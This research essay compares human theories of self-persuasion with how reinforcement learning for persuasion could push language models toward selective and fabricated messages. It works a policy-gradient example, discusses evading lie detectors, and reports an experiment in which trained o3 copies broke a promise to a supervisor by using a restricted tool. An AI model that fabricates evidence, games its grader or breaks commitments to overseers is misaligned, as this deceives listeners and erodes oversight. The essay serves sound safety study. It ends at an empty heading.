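Suppose a furniture salesperson tells a customer that a pine table is oak. If she knows it is pine, she has to remember that while making her answers about its weight and grain fit oak. This effort is tiring, and according to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, it seems to be the most important source of cues that someone is lying. People telling an unrehearsed lie pause for longer and speak in a higher pitch. They also control themselves so tightly that they blink, fidget and gesture less. A salesperson who has told the same lie forty times is less likely to show these cues, so by this reasoning she has less to gain from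 believing it.

Von Hippel and Trivers also propose a benefit of self-deception that doesn't depend on any particular lie. People who overrate themselves show more confidence than they have earned, and others reward confidence. Scientific American describes a test of this idea in which von Hippel and other colleagues followed almost 1,000 Australian high school boys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, though not mentally healthier or better at sport. Overrating their intelligence didn't make them more popular, perhaps because teenage boys care more about sport. That explanation came after the result, so the study supports the theory for only one of the two traits.

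Self-deception also raises the question of how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that parts of the mind can work separately. In their account, people have unconscious memories and attitudes that differ from their conscious ones, and automatic reactions that differ from their considered ones. The salesperson might have seen the supplier's invoice for pine and still not have it in mind when she talks to customers.

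### Whether listeners can catch a liar

If listeners can't spot lies, a speaker gains little by hiding the signs of lying. Experiments suggest that people are bad at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo reviewed these experiments in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these experiments make lies unusually hard to catch. The listener typically watches a stranger and can't ask questions, and the liar has little reason to be nervous because little is at stake. Our ancestors mostly lied to people who knew them well, could press them for details and would remember being cheated.

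The reply is reasonable, but it sets aside most of the available evidence, which makes the premise about cues difficult to test. If sincere belief protects a speaker from detection, it should help most against listeners who are looking for lies. In the Munich interviews, however, contestants' confidence had no detectable benefit with interviewers who had taken the lie-detection tutorial. This is only mild evidence against the theory, because the estimate was imprecise and a short tutorial may teach people to look for the wrong things.

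The premise about punishment doesn't depend on reading faces. The customer may find out that the table is pine when a carpenter repairs it a year later. By then no one is watching the salesperson for signs of lying, but it still matters a great deal whether she knew. Someone who doubts that people show useful signs of lying can therefore still accept that sincere belief protects a speaker's reputation.

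### The cost of acting on a false belief

The belief that makes a speaker convincing also guides what the speaker does elsewhere. This belief-action coupling explains why self-deception has a downside. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, illustrates it with a thermometer. Suppose you check the thermometer every morning and always dress too warmly. You could tamper with it so that it reads 70°F when the temperature is 65°F. You would then dress correctly, but on a 30°F night it would read 35°F, and you would leave your potted plants outside to freeze. It is better to leave the thermometer alone and change your rule about when to put on a sweater.

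Pinker uses this argument against the popular idea that people are overoptimistic because optimism motivates them. Suppose a venture has a 35 percent chance of success and is worth attempting at those odds. A mind that only attempts ventures with a better than 50 percent chance would attempt this one if it deluded itself into seeing a 70 percent chance. But a mind that accepted anything above 30 percent would attempt it without the delusion, and could still use the accurate figure for other decisions.

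An audience changes this, because listeners try to work out what the speaker believes. A salesperson can easily decide to say that a table is oak, but if customers can tell what she really thinks, she has to believe it herself to convince them. Pinker therefore accepts the theory only where there is someone to deceive.

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance of persuading a listener when the speaker sincerely believes the claim, *q* the chance when the speaker is knowingly lying, and *V* what the speaker gains from persuading. Let *C* be the expected loss from all the other decisions that the false belief will distort. Believing is then better than lying if

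(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*.

Any saved effort and any lighter punishment can be added to the left side.

Suppose an adviser earns $500 for each client who buys a fund. She persuades 30 percent of clients if she privately doubts the fund and 33 percent if she believes in it. Her belief therefore earns her an extra $15 per client on average, or $1,500 a year if she sees 100 clients. If she also puts $50,000 of her own money into the fund, and it returns 2 percent a year less than the alternative, the belief costs her $1,000 a year and she still comes out ahead. If she invests $100,000, it costs her $2,000 a year and she would be better off doubting the fund. This comparison leaves out the option of telling clients the truth, which might serve her better still.

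Von Hippel and Trivers's theory is about tendencies that benefited our ancestors on average. They don't suppose that anyone does this calculation, and their theory allows for people like the adviser with $100,000, whose self-deception is a mistake. It does imply that a mind would benefit from keeping *C* low, and Pinker describes one way to do so. In his strict sense, self-deception requires two representations of the same fact: an inflated one to show to other people and an accurate one that keeps the person in touch with reality. If the adviser could use the inflated one when selling and the accurate one when investing, believing would cost her nothing.

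Evidence that advisers buy the funds they sell suggests that people don't neatly separate what they argue from what they believe. It is also unclear how much people resist believing their own arguments when being wrong has worse consequences. Schwardmann and colleagues cite one experiment in which people's beliefs responded to the consequences of being wrong and two in which they didn't. Their own debating study increased the prize for accuracy tenfold, but the results were inconclusive.

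### A one-sided sample of arguments

People could also come to believe their own case without gaining anything from the belief. A debater might have 15 minutes to prepare for a motion where a good argument for either side takes about three minutes to find. If she spends 12 minutes on her own side and three on the other, she will find four arguments for her side and one against, entirely because of how she divided her time. She will conclude that the sides are about equal if she remembers this, but that hers is much stronger if she only counts her arguments.

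This explanation has two parts, a biased sample and a failure to allow for the bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, looked for the biased sample in salary negotiations. They distinguished three ways a negotiator's view of the facts could become biased. She might perceive them differently from the start, as when Princeton students watching a film of a football game against Dartmouth counted more than twice as many fouls by Dartmouth as by their own team. She might perceive them fairly but remember more of those that helped her, or she might remember them all but give more weight to the helpful ones.

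In their second experiment, 180 people bargained in pairs, one for a teachers' union and the other for a board of education. Some pairs also received a page of background events, such as larger classes and a new tuition benefit, which a separate group of readers had judged to favour neither side. After bargaining, these pairs listed the facts they remembered and rated the importance of each. They remembered an average of 4.18 facts that supported their own side and 3.52 that supported the other. They did not rate the facts that supported their own side as more important.

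Thompson and Loewenstein conclude that selective memory fits their results best, but its role in their data appears fairly small. Among board members, each extra fact remembered for their own side went with a "fair" salary about $37.50 lower. The average imbalance was two thirds of a fact, which corresponds to about $25, while the two sides' ideas of a fair salary differed by $259 on average. The result for teachers is harder to interpret because the text describes those with more lopsided memories as wanting higher salaries, but the printed equation has the opposite sign. The teachers' average answer agrees with the equation, though the relationship was not statistically significant.

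Memory for background events also can't explain why teachers who received no background page thought $25,122 was fair, when an even split was $25,000. Thompson and Loewenstein mention that people may discount unwelcome facts when they first read them, and don't rule out that people see what they want to see.

The debating tournaments provide a second test. Before each debate, Schwardmann and colleagues asked speakers how many arguments they had thought of for each side. On average, speakers had almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and about half an argument more if they counted only very strong ones. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs, 44 percent of the shift in confidence and 58 percent of the shift in donations. The figure for donations means little because the shift in donations was too small to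 distinguish from chance.

These percentages rest on the assumption that the imbalance in arguments causes the change in belief. If debaters who have already convinced themselves think of supporting arguments more easily, the true shares are lower. A count of arguments is also a crude measure and might miss much of what one-sided preparation does. Fifteen minutes spent building a case makes some facts vivid and familiar without adding to the list of arguments.

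Schwardmann and colleagues infer from the results that debaters fail to allow for the bias. Debaters know that they prepared one side, so if they fully corrected for that, their beliefs should not change. People may be bad at this kind of correction, as other research on misleading samples suggests. Or they may avoid it because they want to believe in their side, in which case wanting to persuade has a role after all.

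### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, explain this one-sided search by proposing that reasoning exists to produce and evaluate arguments. If the purpose of reasoning is to win other people over, a mind that mainly finds arguments for its own side is working as it should. The usual view, that people reason in order to know more and decide better, makes it puzzling that reasoning so often leads to distorted beliefs and poor decisions. On Mercier and Sperber's account, self-persuasion is a by-product, because speakers who collect arguments to convince someone else also hear all of those arguments themselves.

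Mercier and Sperber's theory and von Hippel and Trivers's theory of self-deception both start from the benefits of persuading people. Von Hippel and Trivers think that believing a case helps the speaker persuade others of it, while Mercier and Sperber think that the arguments persuade the audience and the speaker's change of mind need not help at all. Mercier told Scientific American that overconfidence may well backfire in the long run. He also thinks the term "self-deception" is misleading, since no part of a person is deliberately fooling another part.

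Mercier and Sperber also hold that people evaluate arguments as well as produce them, so hearing the other side should do some good. The debates partly support this. Before debating, speakers whose politics matched the motion had factual beliefs 4.6 percentage points more favourable to it than speakers whose politics didn't. Afterwards, the gap was 1.4 points, though both estimates have wide margins of error. The gap between the assigned sides closed much less, from about 7 points to 5. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debaters kept rehearsing their assigned side during the hour, while many were arguing against their own politics. So people may learn from an opponent's arguments on questions where they are not currently being asked to win the argument.

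Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects to the evolutionary part of the theory. Mercier and Sperber rely on the claim that getting other people to share your beliefs is an advantage, and Dogramaci thinks they have not argued for it adequately. Sometimes it is a disadvantage. If I know where the best berries grow, for example, convincing you of it leaves fewer for me. The objection matters less for explaining paid and assigned persuaders, because they clearly gain when others agree with them. We can accept that a salesperson searches for arguments one-sidedly, and comes to believe them, without accepting any account of how reasoning evolved.

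### Dissonance and self-signalling

Two further explanations concern the speaker's self-image. The theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when they have said something that conflicts with what they believe, and that they change the belief because they can't take back the words. In Festinger and Carlsmith's classic 1959 experiment, students did a boring task and then told someone else that it was enjoyable. Students who were paid $1 to do this later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting, on a scale from −5 to 5, than students who weren't asked to say anything. Those who were paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher.

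Dissonance theory explains this result well. Twenty dollars, a considerable sum in 1959, was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so the students who received it could admit to themselves that they had lied. One dollar was a poor reason, so the students who received it were more comfortable deciding that the task wasn't so dull. The result does not refute von Hippel and Trivers, whose theory might seem to imply that larger payments produce more self-deception. The students received the money for making the statement, whether or not anyone believed them, so the larger sum gave them no extra reason to be convincing.

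According to the self-signalling account, people are unsure what sort of person they are and draw conclusions from their own actions, much as an observer would. This gives them a reason to act in ways that reflect well on them, even in private. Chen and Gesche explain their advisers' behaviour this way. An adviser who recommended a risky gamble for a bonus, and then chose something else for herself, would have to conclude that she had given the advice for the money. If she takes the gamble too, she can think of her advice as sincere.

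Self-signalling can also leave a person half convinced. In *Protesting too much*, a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers's article, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec recall the lady in *Hamlet* whose vow of fidelity is so insistent that it arouses suspicion. She may be a hypocrite trying to fool her audience, or she may be trying to fool herself and protesting so much because she has not quite managed it. This makes it hard to measure beliefs by asking people what they believe, because a person who is trying to convince herself may give the same answer as a person who is convinced.

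### What each explanation requires

Some of these explanations apply only to speakers with a body and a reputation. Another is that people search for arguments on only one side, which could mislead almost anything that forms beliefs from a sample of the available arguments.

| Explanation | What it requires | When beliefs should shift most |
|---|---|---|
| Self-deception (von Hippel and Trivers) | A body that leaks cues, limited mental effort or a reputation that lying can damage | Before persuading a suspicious listener, when being wrong costs little |
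| One-sided sample (Thompson and Loewenstein) | A biased sample of facts or arguments, and a failure to allow for the bias | When there is a lot of mixed evidence to choose from |
| Reasoning for argument (Mercier and Sperber) | A habit of searching for arguments on one's own side, and the same failure to allow for it | Whenever there is a case to defend |
| Dissonance reduction | A self-image that a false statement threatens, and discomfort at the conflict | After a false statement with little outside excuse |
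| Self-signalling | A self-image that depends on one's own actions, and uncertainty about one's motives | When a choice would reveal something unflattering |

Any one of the requirements for self-deception would be enough to make sincere belief useful. But the theory is incomplete without a process that produces the belief, and a one-sided search for information is an obvious candidate. In the experiment by Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, people who had to present a man as likable stopped watching videos of him once they had seen enough good behaviour. Von Hippel told Scientific American that the study contained every step of Trivers's account, in which people process information in a biased way, convince themselves and then convince others. Someone who thinks the belief is a by-product would expect the same three steps, but would say that people search one-sidedly only because they need material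 for a speech, not because the resulting belief will help them.

### Which results favour which explanation

The timing of the Munich result favours the self-deception theory. Dissonance theory does not easily explain why contestants became more confident before the interviews, when they had not yet made any statement to justify. A one-sided search could explain it only if the contestants had already started rehearsing in their heads, which they may have done.

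Dissonance and self-signalling also explain debaters' changes in belief poorly. Everybody knows that sides are assigned at random, so nobody can judge a debater's honesty or convictions by the position she argues for. She has a strong excuse for saying things she doesn't believe, yet her beliefs still shift. Paid advisers, by contrast, chose what to recommend, and the bonus made their motives suspect. Self-signalling best fits those who then took the risky gamble themselves, though an adviser who had sincerely come to like the gamble would have taken it too.

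In the experiments on commissions and lawsuits, people were less biased if they saw the evidence before they learned which conclusion would benefit them. This is what one would expect if bias enters while people are taking in the evidence. It also shows that people can't simply adopt whatever belief would be useful. An adviser who has already taken in an unfavourable fact finds it hard to disregard, however much she would gain by doing so.

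Of these theories, only self-deception claims that belief helps the speaker to persuade. Schwardmann and colleagues tested this claim using the scores that the tournament judges gave individual speakers. Debaters had answered factual questions before they knew their sides, so chance determined whether their existing beliefs suited the side they later received. Debaters scored slightly higher when those beliefs suited their side, and also when their beliefs or confidence favoured it just before the debate. None of these results was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the advantage was at most about 0.03 standard deviations in score for each standard deviation of agreement.

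Even a firm result would have had at least two possible explanations. A debater who already believes that the facts favour her side may speak with more conviction, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect. She may also know more useful facts, and judges reward good material. The Munich experiment separates these explanations better because contestants could only state a number. Most of the benefit of confidence did not come from that number, so the interviewers must have responded to how contestants spoke or behaved.

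More successful debaters had less biased factual beliefs than the others. This counts against the idea that believing your own case helps you win, since the people who win most should then be especially prone to it. Perhaps practised speakers can sound sincere without being sincere, so they have less need to deceive themselves. But the more successful debaters were no less overconfident in their assigned side, and the imbalance in arguments explained this overconfidence better than it explained the factual beliefs. Experience may teach debaters to judge facts more accurately but not to discount a case they have just spent a quarter of an hour building.

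## What a reward for changing minds does to a model's weights

Theories of human self-persuasion rely on facts about people, such as that their voices can give away a lie and that lying can ruin their reputations. Whether any of these theories could apply to a language model depends on how reinforcement learning changes the model's weights when it rewards attitude change. For a small example, this change can be calculated by hand.

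### The policy-gradient rule

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some version of the policy-gradient rule, a formula for changing the weights so that the average reward goes up. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the standard form. For a model that writes persuasive messages, it is

∇*J*(θ) = E[*A*(*s*, *m*) × ∇ log π(*m* | *s*)].

- θ stands for all of the model's weights, and *J*(θ) for the average reward that a model with those weights earns. ∇*J*(θ) is the direction in which to change the weights so that *J* rises fastest.
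- *s* is the situation, meaning everything the model has read so far, and *m* is the message it writes. π(*m* | *s*) is the probability of that message in that situation.
- *A*(*s*, *m*) is the advantage, which is the reward for the message minus the average reward in that situation.
- ∇ log π(*m* | *s*) is the change to the weights that would make the message more likely.
- E means an average over situations and over the messages that the model itself writes.

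The model writes a batch of messages, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The reward enters this rule only through the advantage, which is a single number. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a model to persuade another model, the receiver, to endorse a claim. They gave the persuading model the true state of the world before it wrote, but the reward depended only on the receiver's final position, not on whether that position was correct.

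Wei and colleagues used a version of the rule called group relative policy optimization, which compares several outputs for the same prompt. It also gives every word of a message the same advantage. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that if a model working on a mathematics problem writes faulty code, notices the error and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the faulty code along with the correction. Similarly, if a prosecutor's message succeeds because of one sound argument but also contains an invented witness, training makes both more likely.

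### One training step

Suppose a model can write three types of message. An honest message presents the evidence fairly, a selective one mentions only the facts that help persuade, and a fabricated one adds an invented fact. The network gives each type a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A real network gives logits to word fragments instead of whole messages, but the arithmetic is the same.

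The average reward is 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.245. The gradient for each type's logit is the type's probability multiplied by its advantage, a special case of the general formula that Yao and colleagues derive.

| Message | Probability | Belief shift (reward) | Advantage | Logit gradient | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.2 | −0.045 | −0.0315 | 0.60 |
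| Selective | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.055 | 0.0138 | 0.33 |
| Fabricated | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.0178 | 0.07 |

With a step size of 10, the logits change by −0.315, 0.138 and 0.178. Multiplying each old probability by *e* to the power of its change gives 0.511, 0.287 and 0.060. These add up to 0.857, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

Honest messages become less common, even though they persuade people, because they persuade less than the average message. Fabricated messages persuade twice as well as selective ones, but their share rises by only two percentage points, while the share of selective messages rises by eight. This is because the model rarely fabricates, so fabrication has little influence on the first step.

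This changes if training continues with the same step size:

| Steps | Honest | Selective | Fabricated | Average belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.283 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.510 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.575 |

Selective messages first replace honest ones, and then fabricated messages replace both. Yao and colleagues found the same two stages in a toy example with three actions. They were interested in mathematical reasoning, where long training helps because it eventually finds the rare option with the highest reward, which is a better solution. In persuasion, that option may be a lie. A developer who stopped after two steps might conclude that training had mostly taught the model to be selective.

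The example assumes that fabrication stays equally persuasive no matter how often the model does it. Human customers talk to each other and leave reviews, so this would be a strange assumption about them, but it is realistic for training against a simulated listener whose weights don't change, like the one Cheng and You used.

### If the model never fabricates

The algorithm can only reinforce messages that the model writes. A batch of 20 messages in exactly the expected proportions contains 14 honest, 5 selective and 1 fabricated, and produces the update in the first table. But a batch of 20 has a 36 percent chance of containing no fabrication. If it contains 15 honest messages and 5 selective ones, the fabricated logit doesn't change. The probability of fabrication still rises slightly, from 0.050 to 0.054, because the three probabilities have to add up to one.

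If the model fabricated only once in a million messages, a training run might never include an example. Training would then favour selective messages, the best option the model had tried. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) explains that the policy-gradient update for an action shrinks with the action's probability, whereas the update from a supplied example in supervised fine-tuning does not. A developer who fine-tunes a model on sales transcripts that contain lies can therefore teach it lies it would never have produced on its own.

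According to a theorem in *SAGE* (2026), if a model trained with standard reinforcement learning methods writes a rewarded output with non-negligible probability, the original model must already have had a non-negligible probability of writing it. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of attempts at most of their questions before and after training. One trained model solved 48 questions that the original never had, but failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once.

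*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) seems to show the opposite, but it relies on eight initial attempts per problem, which are too few to prove that success was out of reach. It tracked 3,795 problems that a model failed in all of its first eight attempts, and the model solved about 65 percent of them at least once during training. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem will fail eight times in a row 92 percent of the time. Likewise, a developer who finds no fabrication in a handful of messages before training has learned very little about whether the model ever fabricates.

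Reinforcement learning for persuasion is unlikely to lack fabrications to reinforce at the start. The models that Wei and colleagues trained already invented about one claim per trial against a stubborn juror before any reinforcement learning.

### Why the reward is indifferent to belief

Suppose two models sell furniture online. One represents a table as oak and the other represents it as pine, but for every customer they write each possible message with the same probability. The average reward is

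*J* = Σ *D*(*s*) × π(*m* | *s*) × *R*(*s*, *m*),

where the sum runs over all situations and messages, *D*(*s*) is how often a situation comes up and *R*(*s*, *m*) is the average belief shift the message produces. Every term is the same for both models, so they earn the same reward. What either of them represents as true does not appear in the formula.

The reward therefore favours a false internal belief only if that belief changes the text in a way that makes it more persuasive. In the earlier inequality for when belief beats lying, (*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*, the two chances of persuading are equal if the believing and lying models write the same messages, so the left side is zero. If the reward covers only the messages, a false belief can't spoil any other rewarded decision, so *C* is zero too. Both sides are above zero for the adviser who believes in a bad fund.

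One important limit of this argument is that the reward also does nothing to protect accurate beliefs. If a training step happens to damage the model's representation of what the table is made of without changing its sales messages, no later step will repair it.

Models with equal rewards can still receive different updates, because the term ∇ log π(*m* | *s*) depends on how the network produced the message. Two models might both output "oak", one because it represents the table as oak and the other because that word sells tables. They get the same reward, but the algorithm strengthens different computations in each. So we can't predict from the reward alone what training does to a model's beliefs.

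### Which human requirements a text-only model meets

People who believe their own falsehoods avoid giving off the involuntary cues of lying, such as a higher pitch or less fidgeting. A juror who only reads a model's messages can't hear or see such cues. Text can also contain cues, such as vague details and unnecessary qualifications, but training adjusts the model's choice of words directly. If hedging makes a lie less convincing, training can remove the hedging without changing the belief behind the lie.

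Lying is also tiring for people, but a standard language model does the same amount of computation for each word fragment whether the sentence is true or false. It may need more words to plan a lie if it reasons in writing first, though the reward that Wei and colleagues used doesn't penalise length. Models may still have a weaker equivalent of effort. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training might favour faster or simpler computations, and a model that no longer encodes a claim as false has one less thing to represent. Nobody has shown that this matters for persuasion.

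An outcome-only reward includes no punishment, but developers can add it. In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned strategy, such as false information or threats, that a judge model detected in a conversation. In the three-message example, this penalty would lower the reward for fabrication from 0.6 to 0.3, the same as for a selective message. Fabrication would still earn more than honesty, which earns 0.2. If the judge detected only half of the fabrications, the average penalty would be 0.15, and fabrication would remain the best option, with an average reward of 0.45.

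A model gains nothing by believing the claims it invents, even when training penalizes them. The judge model checks only whether the evidence supports a claim and, unlike people, doesn't treat honest mistakes more leniently.

A developer could recreate the human pressure toward self-deception by penalising a model only for deliberate lies, as identified by a detector that reads its internal activity. The model could then avoid the penalty by representing its falsehoods as true. Mallen and Shlegeris also warn that training against such detectors may change a model's internal activity in ways that make them fail, even if the model isn't trying to evade them.

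Cognitive dissonance and self-signalling require a self-image that lying can threaten. The reward has no term for discomfort, so any reluctance to lie would have to come from the model's persona. This persona is a character learned from human text, and its traits appear together in the model's outputs.

The one-sided search for arguments is the explanation that applies most easily to language models, because it needs no body, reputation or feelings. After a model writes three speeches for the prosecution, the conversation is full of arguments for conviction. If someone then asks whether the defendant is guilty, those arguments may influence the answer, much as 15 minutes of preparation influences a debater. This effect would require no reward, and starting a new conversation should remove it.

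A lasting version would require training to change how the model weighs evidence in general. That seems more likely if the model always argues the same side. Wei and colleagues' model always argued for the prosecution, whereas debaters may support a motion in one round and oppose a different one in the next. A simple test would be to train one model on both sides of the same trials and another only on the prosecution.

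### How assertion and belief could still move together

A model uses the same weights for everything, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it can learn to assert falsehoods without any effect on its beliefs. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) derives how training on one set of prompts changes the output for a different prompt. Roughly, the change is a sum over the training examples, and each example counts in proportion to its reward and to how similarly the outputs for its prompt and the other prompt depend on the weights. So if training makes a model more likely to tell customers that a table is oak, it can also make the model more likely to say "oak" to someone who asks for the truth. How much more likely depends on that similarity.

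The overlap might be large or small. A network can learn to say different things to a customer and to an auditor, just as it can write both a hero's lines and a villain's. But training starts from a network that already connects facts with statements about them, and Turner thinks it is easier to change a network in ways that build on concepts it already has. For example, an agent that already runs from wolves can quickly learn to run from large furry animals.

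The variety of the training also matters, because training strengthens widely applicable patterns more than narrow ones, as Mallen and Shlegeris note. A false belief about whether anyone reported a phantom in Hammersmith would help a prosecutor in only one of the 1,121 trials that Wei and colleagues trained on, while a general readiness to make unsupported claims could help in most of them. Varied trials should therefore favour the general habit. By the same reasoning, a model that sells one product to a million customers is more likely to develop a false belief about a particular fact, because that belief would be useful in every conversation.

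Even a general habit could involve a change in belief. In a footnote, Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding model that loses reward because it won't hard-code an answer to pass a faulty test. Training might make it want to cheat, or it might make it believe that the developers asked for this. Similarly, a prosecutor model trained to persuade might stop caring whether the evidence supports a claim, or it might adopt a looser idea of what counts as support. Its speeches would be the same in either case, but its answers would differ if it were asked to assess the evidence truthfully. Wei and colleagues did find that later versions of their models were worse at recognising fabrications.

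Truthful habits from earlier training provide another route. Models learn what honesty means very early because they train on so much human text, and Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that this makes such concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Suppose a model selling furniture represents the table as pine, and so adds a caveat to one in five of its claims that the table is oak. A claim with a caveat shifts the customer's belief by 0.1, and one without shifts it by 0.6. The model averages 0.5, while a model that represented the table as oak, and so added no caveats, would average 0.6.

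Here the model's belief does change the text, so it can affect the reward. But the reward doesn't specifically favour the false belief, because a model that knew the table was pine and left out the caveats would also average 0.6. Training could remove the caveats by weakening the model's honesty or by corrupting its knowledge. Weakening its honesty seems easier when there are many products, since that one change would work for all of them.

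The effect is different again for agents, models that take actions as well as write messages. If the furniture model also orders replacement parts, and its reward depends on ordering the right ones, then mistakenly believing the table is oak will lower its reward. *C* is no longer zero, and belief-action coupling returns, though only for beliefs that affect rewarded actions. Acting on beliefs therefore tends to protect an agent's accuracy, but it doesn't make the agent honest.

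Accurate beliefs can even help with persuasion. Cheng and You base their work on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which the receiver knows how the sender chooses its messages. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50 percent likely. A prosecutor could call the case strong against all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. A prosecutor who sincerely believed that everyone was guilty would call all 100 cases strong, so the judge would learn nothing and convict nobody. The deceptive prosecutor wins more convictions because they know who is innocent. This advantage disappears if the listener doesn't know the prosecutor's record, as with a simulated juror who hears only one case.

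### The dispute over what reward instils

Researchers disagree about whether training changes what a model wants, as well as what it believes. In particular, they disagree about Turner's claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training does not by default make a model want reward.

The essay describes a robot that earns reward for putting away trash in a blue room. The robot could learn to put trash away because it expects reward, or because it expects the wall to be blue. Turner asks why anyone would single out the first possibility, since early in training the robot's computations are mostly about trash. The essay also addresses theorems showing that some learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. These theorems require the agent to explore far more than it would in the real world. Someone who never tries cocaine, for example, doesn't become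 addicted, however rewarding it would have been.

The blue room is a weaker analogy for language models, because their training text contains a lot about rewards and grading but gives them no special reason to focus on walls. Thinking about the score is also useful, unlike thinking about the wall. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that habits tailored to familiar tasks don't help with a new kind of task, whereas a model that works out what will score well can succeed immediately, and training then reinforces that approach. They add that a separate habit for each kind of reward might be enough if developers use only a few kinds. A model that only argues before one simulated juror therefore has less need to think about its score than a model trained on trials, sales and negotiations together.

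A more basic objection, from a comment in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, is that Turner's thesis fails even for the policy-gradient methods the essay is about, because of meta-learning. In meta-learning, a network trained on many tasks acquires a learning procedure of its own. That procedure could look for whatever earns reward in a new task, even though the training algorithm only reinforces behaviour.

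Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on reward is too narrow, because the reasons to expect models to seek reward also apply to closely related goals. A model trained to persuade might, for example, seek whatever makes developers keep using it.

The best recent evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned each copy on invented documents about what the grader (the process that scores the model) rewards. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

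The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early copy broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In separate coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more obedient.

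These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training only builds habits that don't depend on the model's beliefs about the grader. They don't show that o3 wants reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour for any reason. Turner defines a reward optimizer more strictly, and the essay did not analyse pretrained language models. Even if the policy-gradient rule does not create a desire for reward, a model that already has the concept of a grader could learn to use that concept.

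Habits could still explain much bad behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a coding model that always skips difficult tests without reasoning about its reward. A prosecutor could invent witnesses in the same unthinking way. Mallen also concedes in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that this model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motivations.

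The same puzzle exists for people. De Font Reaulx argues that whatever plays the role of reward in humans has to be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal and should also be something people try to achieve. A commission plainly meets the second demand. If a persuasion-trained model also pursues its score, it resembles a salesperson on commission more closely than the policy-gradient rule alone would suggest. It might fabricate when it expects fabrication to earn a higher score and stop when it expects honesty to score higher, whereas a model with only a habit of fabricating would carry on in either case.

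It is harder to measure what a trained model believes if the model tracks its grader. Such a model may treat a request for a truthful answer as another task and give whatever answer it predicts the grader will reward. It could answer accurately even if it would lie again in the next trial, or answer inaccurately even though it represents the facts correctly.

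## Training experiments that reward models for persuading

Whether a reward for changing minds increases fabrication in practice depends on whether fabrications persuade the listener more than honest messages do. Only experiments can show that. Wei and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, their Old Bailey courtroom game. Other researchers have rewarded models for beating a rival message or pleasing the user rather than for changing a belief, and a few have used human listeners instead of simulated ones.

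### The courtroom game

The game uses 1,221 criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. Each comes with a numbered list of evidence that only the prosecutor can see. In one trial, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were charged with stealing a bag of clothes from Charles Henley, a sailor on leave. A constable testified that he found the clothes under a bed in a back room. Mrs Ackerman testified that she had carried the bag into the front room herself and didn't know how it got to the back.

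The prosecutor is instructed to reveal evidence in whatever way makes a conviction most likely, so it may leave out her testimony. It is also instructed to be honest about what it presents, so it may not make evidence up.

The list also makes fabrication easy to define. A claim counts as a fabrication if it presents as part of the record a witness, object, document, date or number that appears in neither the list nor the description of the charge. In an open debate, a checker would instead have to find out whether each claim is true.

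The juror is a larger language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The stubborn version's instructions tell it to demand overwhelming evidence and to discount vague or merely rhetorical arguments. The instructions for both the stubborn and neutral versions state that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it reveals "is always true".

The prosecutor can get a reward of at most 0.9 for shifting the belief of the stubborn juror, which starts at a 0.1 probability of guilt, and at most 0.5 for shifting the neutral juror's. Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about four and eight billion weights, for 100 steps each. They set aside 100 trials for testing.

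### More convictions and more fabrications

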